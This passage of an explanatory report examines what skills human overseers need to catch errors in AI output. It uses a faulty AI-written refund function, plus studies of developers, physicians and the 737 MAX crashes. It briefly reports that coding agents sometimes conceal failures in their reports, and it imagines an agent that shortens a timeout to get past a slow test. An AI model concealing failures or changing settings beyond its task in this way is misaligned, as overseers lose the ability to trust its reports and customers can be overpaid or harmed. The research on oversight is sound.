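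A test is evidence about a fault only if the fault could have changed its result. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of a double-payment fault at 10%. The function's five passes leave that chance at 10%, because it would pass those tests with or without the fault. If she then runs a test that exposes such faults nine times out of ten, and the function passes, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 1%.

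She must also judge how much harm the fault could do. If the shop makes 1,000 partial refunds a day of $30 each and loses one reply in 200, it will overpay five customers a total of $150 a day.

Once a test shows the double payment, she rejects the change and sends the test back with it. If she can't tell whether the bank would spot and discard the duplicate, she escalates the question to someone who knows.

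| Step | Cue | Knowledge needed | What a tool can supply | Likely failure | Unaided test of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the change should do | The request covers partial refunds but not repeats | The shop resends requests; each approved refund must pay once | The old code and the shop's settings | Takes the AI system's summary as the specification | Read a request and write down what must stay true |
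| 2. List how it could be wrong | The change removes a check that blocked second refunds | How networks and databases fail between stages | A checklist, or an AI system's list of possible faults | Lists only the faults that the tests cover | Read a description of the four stages and say how each could fail |
| 3. Gather evidence | No test simulates a lost reply | How the recorded total changes; which test would expose the fault | Test runs, logs, a step-by-step view of the program | Repeats a full refund, sees no second payment and stops | Write a test that fails on a faulty function and passes on a sound one |
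| 4. Weigh the evidence | Two identical requests pay $60, and the test passes | What each result rules out; what a double payment costs | The number of passes; the share of replies lost | Counts the passes | Read a set of test results and name the faults still possible |
| 5. Accept, reject or escalate | Nobody has said what the bank does with duplicates | Who can answer; what she has authority to approve | The names of the people responsible for each program | Approves because the deadline is today | Sort prepared cases into accept, reject and escalate, with reasons |

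In the last column, "unaided" means without help from an AI system. The reviewer may still run code.

All these entries come from one imagined fault. A real analysis would draw on interviews with developers who had caught or missed similar faults, and the resulting list would still need testing.

### Which execution skills the reviewer can lose

Some skills that programmers once needed every day are not in the table. The reviewer doesn't have to recall the exact syntax for a database query, because the AI system writes it and the programming tools reject most syntax errors. She doesn't need to type fast either. Bara lists calls to functions that don't exist among AI systems' common errors, but running the code exposes many of these, so the reviewer doesn't need to memorise the contents of every library.

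Three skills from the table are harder to do without. The first is knowing that the shop resends requests. Many programmers learn about repeated requests by building a system that mishandles them, but a colleague could also explain the danger in five minutes. So this skill may not require much practice writing code, at least for faults that somebody has already identified.

Tracing state depends more on programming experience. The reviewer must read unfamiliar code, keep several values in mind and notice when two requests use the same one. She can do this without being able to write the function quickly, but she probably can't do it well if she has never written anything similar.

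Designing a discriminating test falls somewhere in between. She can describe the test in words ("pay $30, lose the reply, send the same request again, and check that the customer has only $30") and have an AI system write it, but she must then read the test's code closely. If the code drops the first request before it reaches the service, instead of dropping the reply, the service receives only one request and pays once. The faulty function then passes a test that looks just like the one she wanted.

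Bara argues that verifying is generally easier than producing. For example, a developer who can't write an optimal sorting algorithm can still verify that one works. Sorting is a favourable case because anyone can say what a correctly sorted list looks like, whereas most of the difficulty with the refund function is in saying what counts as correct. Bara also warns that if nobody on a team can write a unit test (a small test of one piece of code) without AI, the team cannot validate the tests AI writes. The misplaced network failure shows why that is plausible, although being able to read tests well may be enough to validate them.

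### Verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general standard for what overseers must retain, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role needs for their oversight to remain meaningful. Below it, people can still approve outputs but can no longer judge them. An overseer above the threshold has three capacities:

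- **Verification:** she can find contradictions and unsupported steps in an output, even a fluent one.
- **Reconstruction:** she can rebuild the reasoning behind it, including its assumptions and tradeoffs, without an automated summary.
- **Boundary awareness:** she can recognise missing evidence, ambiguity or serious risk, and stop or escalate.

In the refund review, the developer uses verification when she designs her test and weighs the results, reconstruction when she follows the total through two requests, and boundary awareness when she escalates the question about the bank. The first two steps fit these capacities less neatly because they depend on knowing how the shop works. Lin and colleagues treat such knowledge as part of a mental model that supports all three capacities. A reviewer who doesn't know that the shop resends requests will trace only one request, choose the wrong test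 and see no reason to escalate.

Lin and colleagues agree that developers can forget syntax, but want them to be able to reason about invariants, failure modes and the intent behind a design. They find it harder to separate oversight from execution in medicine. They say that doctors need not be able to diagnose without AI, but should retain the basics of constructing a differential, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Constructing that list is a large part of diagnosis, and one of their proposed checks has doctors do it without AI.

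They also treat verification as a matter of both ability and willingness. They distinguish the threshold from automation bias, but warn that a person who is no longer inclined to challenge an output becomes a spectator.

Lin and colleagues offer a three-part template for applying the standard to a particular job, and fill it in for software engineering, healthcare and education. The last column below applies it to the refund function.

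| Part of the template | Software engineering | Refund function |
|---|---|---|
| What people must still understand | Assumptions, invariants and failure paths; design tradeoffs and intent | Each approved refund pays once, even if the shop resends the request |
| Independent checks | Walking through invariants, diagnosing planted bugs, giving reasons before extending code, tracing the cause of an incident | Find a planted double payment without AI help, and explain from the logs how it happened |
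| Signs of failure | Developers hand debugging back to the AI system; hidden faults go undetected; the design drifts | After a double payment, the reviewer releases the AI system's fix without being able to say why it should work |

Lin and colleagues exclude AI help from the checks to find out whether people can still reason when that help is missing, late or in dispute. They don't propose banning AI tools from daily work.

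### Whether oversight collapses at a threshold

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses once understanding falls below a threshold, instead of declining gradually with it. While the AI system works well, it makes up for what its users no longer understand, so their work looks as competent as before. When something unusual happens, they need to reconstruct what the system did and why, but they can't. Small losses of understanding then lead to disproportionate losses of safety.

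This is a position paper and reports no new results. Lin and colleagues do not measure a threshold for any job, and they leave for future work the question of which capacities decline under which kinds of automation.

The failure they describe could also result from a gradual decline in skill that nobody was measuring. Suppose a reviewer's chance of catching a double payment falls steadily from 90% to 50% over four years, and such a fault comes up only once a year. Her team may notice nothing until one gets through, and then conclude that her skill has suddenly collapsed. Regular tests with planted faults could distinguish a gradual decline from a threshold effect, in which her scores would hold steady and then drop sharply.

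A steep fall doesn't require a threshold either. If catching a fault takes three independent abilities, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, she catches 0.9³, or 73%, of faults. If each chance slips to 70%, she catches only 34%. Whether a threshold exists affects how much training an employer should pay for. If there is one, the employer should keep people safely above it and would gain little from further training. If the decline is gradual instead, every improvement in skill adds some safety, and the employer has to decide how much is worth paying for.

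Lin and colleagues also claim that strength in one capacity cannot make up for failure in another. In the refund case, this is true of a reviewer who works alone and has to accept or reject the change. If she can't trace the recorded total, spotting contradictions in the AI system's explanation won't help her much. But if she can escalate, and knows that she can't trace the total, she may send every change involving money to a payments specialist. Her boundary awareness then protects customers, though it also causes delays and many unnecessary referrals. Lin and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest adding a second reviewer or moving oversight to a team with the right abilities. Their claim is therefore more convincing about individuals than about organisations.

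### Writing the competence entry

An employer could record the results of the analysis in the documentation template that Gaube and colleagues developed for human oversight. The template covers the task, the oversight arrangements, and the process of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It also has entries for the overseers' abilities or competencies, authority, responsibility and intentions.

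Gaube and colleagues completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology, and deliberately let the examples differ in style and detail. In the hiring example, the competence entry for the manager who checks individual applicants lists her training in assessing applicants and using the AI system, but not what she can do. The radiology entry lists abilities, such as recognising the ways the AI system fails and combining its outputs with clinical context under time pressure. For insulin delivery, the overseer is usually the patient, who must be able to relate the device's readings to symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, an ability that an examiner could test directly.

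Software is not among the four examples. The template distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over time and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. For the refund function, the competence entries might read:

| Layer | Person | Weak entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reviewing developer | Has had training in code review and AI tools | Without AI help, finds a planted double payment and writes a test that exposes it |
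| Systemic | Payments engineer | Understands the payment system | Given a day's records, finds refunds that the bank paid more often than the shop approved |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Knows the relevant rules | Given a report of double payments, says who must be told and by when |

The payments engineer can catch errors the reviewer missed by comparing the refunds the shop approved with what the bank paid out. If the shop approved $6,000 of refunds yesterday and the bank paid out $6,090, the reviewer may have missed a bug that sent three extra payments of $30. The engineer can find these payments without reading the refund function, but only after the money has gone.

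Filling in all the layers can also reveal gaps in who checks what. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen here if the reviewer and the payments engineer each assumed the other had checked for repeated requests. The template has a place for the required competence but no method for identifying it, so the task analysis has to come first.

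### When an agent takes many steps

So far the reviewer has had one finished change to check. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, make the job harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), another position paper, says that a person who approves an agent's actions must judge each decision as an expert in the task would and anticipate unintended results. She must also keep track of the agent's goals, its plan, what it has already done and the current state of the work, using information from many sources. The paper argues that current interfaces are not built for these demands on memory.

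Suppose an agent takes forty steps to add partial refunds. At step 12, it cuts how long the shop waits for a reply from ten seconds to two, because a slow test is holding it up. At step 31, it replaces the old refund check. A reviewer might reasonably approve either change by itself, but together they are much worse than the original fault. If one reply in 20 takes longer than two seconds, the shop resends 50 of its 1,000 daily requests instead of five, and overpays its customers by $1,500 a day. To catch this, the reviewer has to remember step 12 when she reaches step 31 and see how the two changes interact.

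She also needs to compare the agent's account of its work with the record of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports, and that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. They also warn of "approval fatigue", a problem of workload rather than skill, in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention.

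The timing of review also matters, because an agent with access to the real bank could pay real customers while running a test at step 20, before anyone has seen the finished code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must supervise agents as they work, because nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. But they also recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, and the developer could deny it access to the bank. They further propose having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. That would put steps 12 and 31 side by side, though the reviewer would still have to know why a shorter wait affects refunds. Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is always feasible for systems of several interacting agents, and suggest that engineers may need to build in safeguards before deployment.

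### Whether better tests make this knowledge unnecessary

A team could try to replace the reviewer's knowledge with stronger tools. Some testing programs generate thousands of sequences of requests, including repeated and simultaneous ones. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a given rule under stated assumptions. Bara recommends such tools when no available person can verify an AI system's work, because a human review would then be only for show.

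Both methods need a rule to check, and several reasonable-looking rules for the refund function are wrong or incomplete.

| Rule | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the amount paid | The faulty function obeys this rule and still pays $60 for one mug |
| An order never has two refunds of the same amount | The service would refuse a customer with two broken $30 mugs |
| Each refund number leads to at most one payment | A function that never pays anyone obeys this rule |
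| Each refund number leads to exactly one payment | The shop might create a new number each time it resends a request |

A proof of the first rule would be mathematically sound but would miss the fault. Choosing the last rule and checking its assumption requires knowing that the shop resends requests and whether it reuses the number. An AI system might well suggest the rule, since repeated requests are a familiar danger in payment systems, and it might even find the answer in the shop's code. But if nobody has written down whether two identical requests mean one refund or two, somebody at the shop has to decide.

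The objection is still partly right. Once a specialist has written the correct rule, a tool can apply it to every later change, and the other reviewers may never need to think about lost replies. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgment. They dispute the wider claim that better tools will solve the problem, because explanations can mislead people and no interface fully prevents fatigue. That is a good argument against relying on longer explanations or more detailed logs, but a weaker one against formal verification, because a proof holds even if the reviewer is tired.

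The choice of rule also affects how much human review a team thinks it needs. Bara has teams rate each task by how well defined it is, how easily they can verify the result, how serious an error would be and how well the AI system has done such work before. Where errors are serious, as with payments, even a well-defined and easily verified task gets a full human review, however good the system's record. If the result is hard to verify, the team doesn't use AI for the task. These categories are Bara's untested proposals. A team could easily misapply them here, because the five passing tests make the refund function look easy to verify when it is easy only for someone who has thought of the right test.

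With good tools, then, the shop might need one person who understands repeated requests instead of ten. She would use that knowledge when she wrote the rule, and perhaps not again for years. If another team changed the shop's program to create a new number for every resent request, the proof about the refund function would still hold, but customers would again receive double payments. Somebody would have to recognise that the change in one program had broken an assumption about the other.

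## What observation, interviews and accident inquiries show

The refund analysis assumed that a reviewer works through five steps in order. Real overseers may work differently, and the only way to find out is to watch them, ask them or investigate cases where something went wrong.

### Overseers who did the grading themselves

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each workshop had three participants. Of the twelve, six came from computer science and six from psychology. All had graded work in their subject before, but none had used AI to do it.

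Participants received a sample solution and student answers to two exercises, 41 answers for each, marked with the points the AI system had given. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check whether the points were valid and to identify possible errors. They had 20 minutes to check all 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to do more than skim it.

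Most participants nevertheless started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI system's. They later judged this inefficient and said they could not have met their goal of checking everything. One psychologist pointed out that she still had to read and assess each answer and then compare the points, which made overseeing the system more work for her than grading alone.

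Participants gave several reasons for working this way. The answers looked like the exams they were used to, and one participant returned to old habits despite knowing that the task was oversight. The instructions didn't make clear who was responsible for what. One group felt that a person had to be accountable for each grade because nobody could hold the AI system accountable. Participants also had very little information about the system, such as how confident it was in each grade or where it tended to make mistakes, and one of them thought this made it hard to concentrate on overseeing it.

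That lack of information matters for task analysis. An analyst would probably rank subject knowledge as the most important skill, and all twelve participants had it. But to decide which answers they could safely skip, they also needed to know the system's weaknesses, which grading by hand doesn't teach.

On reflection, participants thought it better to check only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which. Some would have picked unusual answers and those with zero or full points, because they expected the system to do worse on them. One group wanted to find students who had failed because the system was too strict. Others preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Each choice determines which errors a reviewer can find. Someone who reads only the answers with full points may find points that the system should not have given, but will never find a student it wrongly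 failed. Nobody knew whether the system did worse on extreme cases. If its errors were spread evenly, a reviewer who carefully checked 20 of the 82 answers would see only about a quarter of the errors.

In a second session, the groups designed interfaces to discourage regrading. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues did not test whether such changes help. Discouraging regrading could also remove a possible defence against automation bias, because a participant who grades an answer before comparing forms an independent view of it. Regrading might therefore catch more errors per answer, even if it is too slow to cover every answer.

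The workshops can't settle this, because Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone found. They also observed people new to the task in only a single short session. The same people might check far less after a few months of seeing mostly correct grades.

### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's code

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu report interviews with 17 developers, all experienced users of coding agents, held in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day. The researchers asked them what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight for them.

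Developers did much of the oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. When an agent kept misunderstanding the task during planning, one developer would write the most important part of the code himself and give it to the agent as a guide. Execution skill can therefore help an overseer prevent errors as well as find them. The refund analysis did not cover this use because it began with a finished change.

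The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, although Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents as they run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers mostly delegated small tasks, and there is little to watch if an agent finishes in under a minute. Some developers noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-task often failed, and one developer found he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

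Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, and the developers described four shortcuts for doing this. The last column of this table shows how each one applies to the faulty refund function.

| Shortcut | Assumption behind it | How the double payment gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Review the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent did what it planned | The plan was to add up the refunds and compare the total with the amount paid, and the faulty code does exactly that |
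| Rely on passing tests | The tests cover everything that matters | All five tests pass |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | A serious fault will look out of place | The new check looks sensible, and the rule about resending requests is in another program |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The agent knows the area better than the developer | A developer who is new to payments may never have heard of repeated requests |

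One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. He would have satisfied a policy that required line-by-line review, even though he lacked much of the skill that makes such a review useful. Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and trusted the result more when their answers agreed. That is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but agreement is much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same ones.

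Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the speed and volume of agents' work, not as laziness. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let agents work freely on demonstrations that nobody would rely on. A third argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured exactly what the product should do. His proposal would shift the required skill from reading code to specifying what counts as correct, which was the hardest part of the refund review.

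Reviewing an agent's code was difficult even for developers who wanted to do it thoroughly. They found it harder to understand than code they had written themselves, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how independently coding agents work, reports similar worries from a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their understanding of the code. Even so, eleven preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened.

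Interviews are a good way to discover strategies like these and why people use them, but they can't show how accurate the strategies are, because developers can't report faults they never noticed. A developer who relies on passing tests and has had no trouble may have good tests, or may have released bugs that nobody has found yet.

The sample was also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous access to tools. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that developers trust an agent's plan, and Passi is an author of both papers, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

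### What Anthropic's engineers say about their own skills

Relying on an agent may also change what a reviewer can check. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision": using Claude effectively requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much.

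One engineer described how the loss might happen. People who debug a hard problem themselves read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant but teaches them how the system works. When Claude takes them straight to the fault, they don't learn this. Such reading might have taught a developer at the online shop that its program resends requests.

The engineers disagreed about how much this matters. One worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something clever but dangerous in a way only an experienced person would recognise. Others were relaxed. One felt that Claude still made them think problems through and that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. A third doubted that coding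 would ever go back to the way it was.

Some of these replies don't answer the worry about supervision. Even if nobody writes code by hand again, somebody may still need to judge what Claude writes. Being able to recover a skill helps an engineer who has a few weeks to practise, but not a reviewer who has a dangerous change in front of her and doesn't realise she has forgotten anything. The reply about learning faster is better, because if Claude helps people learn what matters for checking, using it could improve their verification skill even while their execution skill declines.

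Which skills people lose also matters. One engineer said they had lost only less important ones, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well, which is compatible with good supervision. A senior engineer felt able to use AI safely because years of programming "the hard way" had taught them what a right answer should look like, but would have been more worried early in their career. Bainbridge had the same concern about the successors of the first plant operators. Some engineers occasionally do a task without Claude to stay sharp, though Anthropic did not test whether this works.

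All these judgments about skill are self-reported, and the study comes from the company that sells Claude. The answers were not anonymous, since the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so the study may overrepresent employees with strong opinions. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and warns that its staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. It also mentions a study by METR, an AI research non-profit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had increased their productivity. People could misjudge their own checking skill just as easily, because a reviewer who no longer notices a certain kind of fault has no way to tell that they are missing it.

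Anthropic also analysed 200,000 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per session. The average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose slightly. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they suggest that engineers were steering the agent less. But the number of messages doesn't show how carefully engineers checked the finished work. In the survey, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, which suggests that they still checked most of it. Anthropic has released more capable models since then, so the amount of checking may have changed.

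### The pilots Boeing assumed

Interviews about everyday work contain little about rare emergencies, for which accident inquiries are often the best available evidence. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared Boeing's assumptions about pilots with what the crews did.

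The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier models and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a system called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

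Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification depended on several assumptions about the pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel (which turns as the stabiliser moves), the change in flight path or the extra force on the control column.
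- They could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force.
- If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which included switching off the electric trim.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but did not simulate any underlying cause. The pilots felt the extra force and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop.

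On the real flights, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crews had to deal with these warnings while MCAS was pushing the nose down, but Boeing's simulator tests had included none of them.

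| Flight | Sensor error | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again; landed using manual trim |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly; crashed |
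| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently switched off the electric trim while the nose was still too heavy; apparently switched it back on shortly before MCAS acted again; crashed |

The crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely took time to find the right procedure. The next crew to fly that aircraft had a sensor error of the same size and crashed. Pilots could respond successfully, but Boeing could not rely on them to do so.

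The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect the pilots' response. This does not show that the pilots lacked skill. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that the report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB was also working from preliminary accident reports. More training might have helped, but so might a clearer display or a system that did not keep moving the stabiliser because of one bad sensor.

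The crashes disprove the assumption that trained crews will always respond correctly and at once, but they can't show how often crews would do so. If the same fault occurred on only these three flights, one crew in three coped. If it had occurred on a hundred flights and the other 97 had landed safely, 98% of crews would have coped. Both rates could be unacceptable for an airliner, but they would suggest very different things about pilots' skills. To find the actual rate, investigators would need to count all flights with the fault, including those that ended without an accident.

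The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to require Boeing, when it assumes that pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, to consider every alert that could accompany that failure. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The second was to require the same of the makers of other large aircraft certified in the United States. The third was to notify foreign regulators.

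In its next two recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then to write those methods into its rules and re-examine the assumptions that its guidance allowed. The FAA and the aviation industry had already noted in a joint study in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In the last two recommendations, the NTSB called for standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots what to do first when several alerts occur together, and then for a requirement to install such tools.

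### Testing the response where it will be needed

An examiner can test whether a pilot "recognises a runaway stabiliser", but a pilot who passes has shown only that she recognises the problem when nothing else is going wrong. A task analysis that starts with the symptom can easily miss the other effects of the same fault. An analyst should therefore start with the cause, trace everything the person will see, hear and feel as a result, and only then ask what response is realistic.

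In the tank example, a burst pipe would lower the water level. It might also reduce the pressure, stop a pump and set off three more alarms while a field operator radios to ask what is happening. Testing operators with the level alarm alone will show whether they can compare two flows, but not whether they will think to do so during a burst. The NRC's tube-rupture scenario, in which the radiation monitors have failed, is more realistic in this respect.

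The same problem affects the competence entry suggested for the refund reviewer, which required her to find a planted double payment without AI help. A reviewer who knows she is being tested will look for a fault, and may look especially hard at the payments, whereas at work nobody tells her that anything is wrong. The interviews with developers suggest that a realistic test should also include a sensible plan, a set of passing tests, a confident summary from the agent and perhaps code in a language she learned last month. The grading workshops suggest that she should have only as much time as she would at work. If her employer expects her to review twelve changes in an afternoon, the test should require the same.

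The simpler test is still worth running because it helps show whether a reviewer who missed the double payment among the twelve changes lacks the skill or whether something else held her back. The radiologist's second look at a scan without the tool's marks serves the same purpose. But only the realistic test can support the claim that her review protects customers.

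## Experiments on who catches errors in AI output

Experiments can measure how many errors people miss, which interviews cannot. Researchers already know which outputs are faulty, so they can count how many of those each reviewer rejects. Most experiments vary reviewers' knowledge of the subject, their knowledge of AI, or the help they get.

### Knowing the subject

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions from medical benchmarks with established answers. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

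The physicians got 70.8% of the questions right alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers, and only one of the 46 did worse with its help. How much they gained depended on whether CORA was right. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply this breakdown of all 736 decisions:

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
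| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When CORA was wrong, the only physicians who finished with the right answer were those who had started with it. This is good evidence that reviewers need to know the subject, though physicians in the study had to do more than verify CORA's answer. A physician who distrusted it but couldn't find a better one was counted as wrong, whereas in a clinic she could refer the patient to a colleague.

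Even physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 17 of 48 cases after seeing CORA's wrong one. In 15 of those 17, they thought at least one cited source supported CORA. When they thought no source did, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Checking citations is sensible, but a source can appear to support an answer that is wrong for the question. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support.

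Researchers can test how much experience helps by showing junior and senior staff the same wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

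When the AI's suggestions were right, the least experienced radiologists were almost as accurate as the most experienced, at 79.7% against 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced. Testing radiologists only on cases the AI got right would hide most of this difference.

Other evidence also suggests that people with more training are better at catching AI errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with about 20 residents in breast imaging, in which a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by roughly 90%, although the residents read written cases instead of images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs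 more often. None of this evidence separates the effect of knowledge from that of confidence, since a senior radiologist may both recognise more errors and be more willing to disagree with a machine.

### Programmers checking AI-written tests

The refund reviewer had to judge whether an AI-written test checked the right thing. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured a similar skill in 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions. Every function came with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the result breaks a stated rule. The programmers had to say whether each assertion was correct, meaning that no valid result would set off the error.

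One function, for example, returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. A faulty assertion for it looks sensible but requires the result to keep repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the assertion checks for [1, 1], so it fails on the correct answer, [1].

The programmers flagged 49% of the faulty assertions and 26% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2.12 for the careful radiologist in the invented CT example. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 for both kinds of judgment, so it would not have helped them decide which assertions to pass to someone else.

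In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared each part of the assertion with the written description, which can miss an error in how the parts fit together. The experiment suggests that many people who can program don't read tests well. A reviewer who does read them well might still not need to write them, as the refund analysis suggested. The experiment had no comparison group of non-programmers, so it doesn't show how much the participants' programming knowledge helped.

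In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software engineers human-written code with parts labelled as AI-generated. Eye tracking showed that the engineers looked longer at a piece of code when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. However, their eyes did not move in shorter steps, which the researchers would have taken as a sign of more thorough reading. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score whether anyone found them, so the study can't show whether the label helps people catch errors.

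### Knowing about AI

If people accept bad advice because they don't understand how AI systems fail, teaching them about AI should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run from June to August 2025, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

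Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received unmodified recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers against an expert rubric.

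Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the physicians given flawed advice would have been right about 62% of the time on the other three, and wrong about four times as often as physicians with unmodified advice.

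The trial can't show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it and an untrained group might have done even worse. It does show that 20 hours of AI training did not protect physicians from errors in a subject they knew.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help trained physicians when they needed it. The 72 physicians worked on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light contained no medical facts, so the physicians' difficulty seems to have come at least partly from not knowing when to look harder. But the light can mislead them if the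 other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

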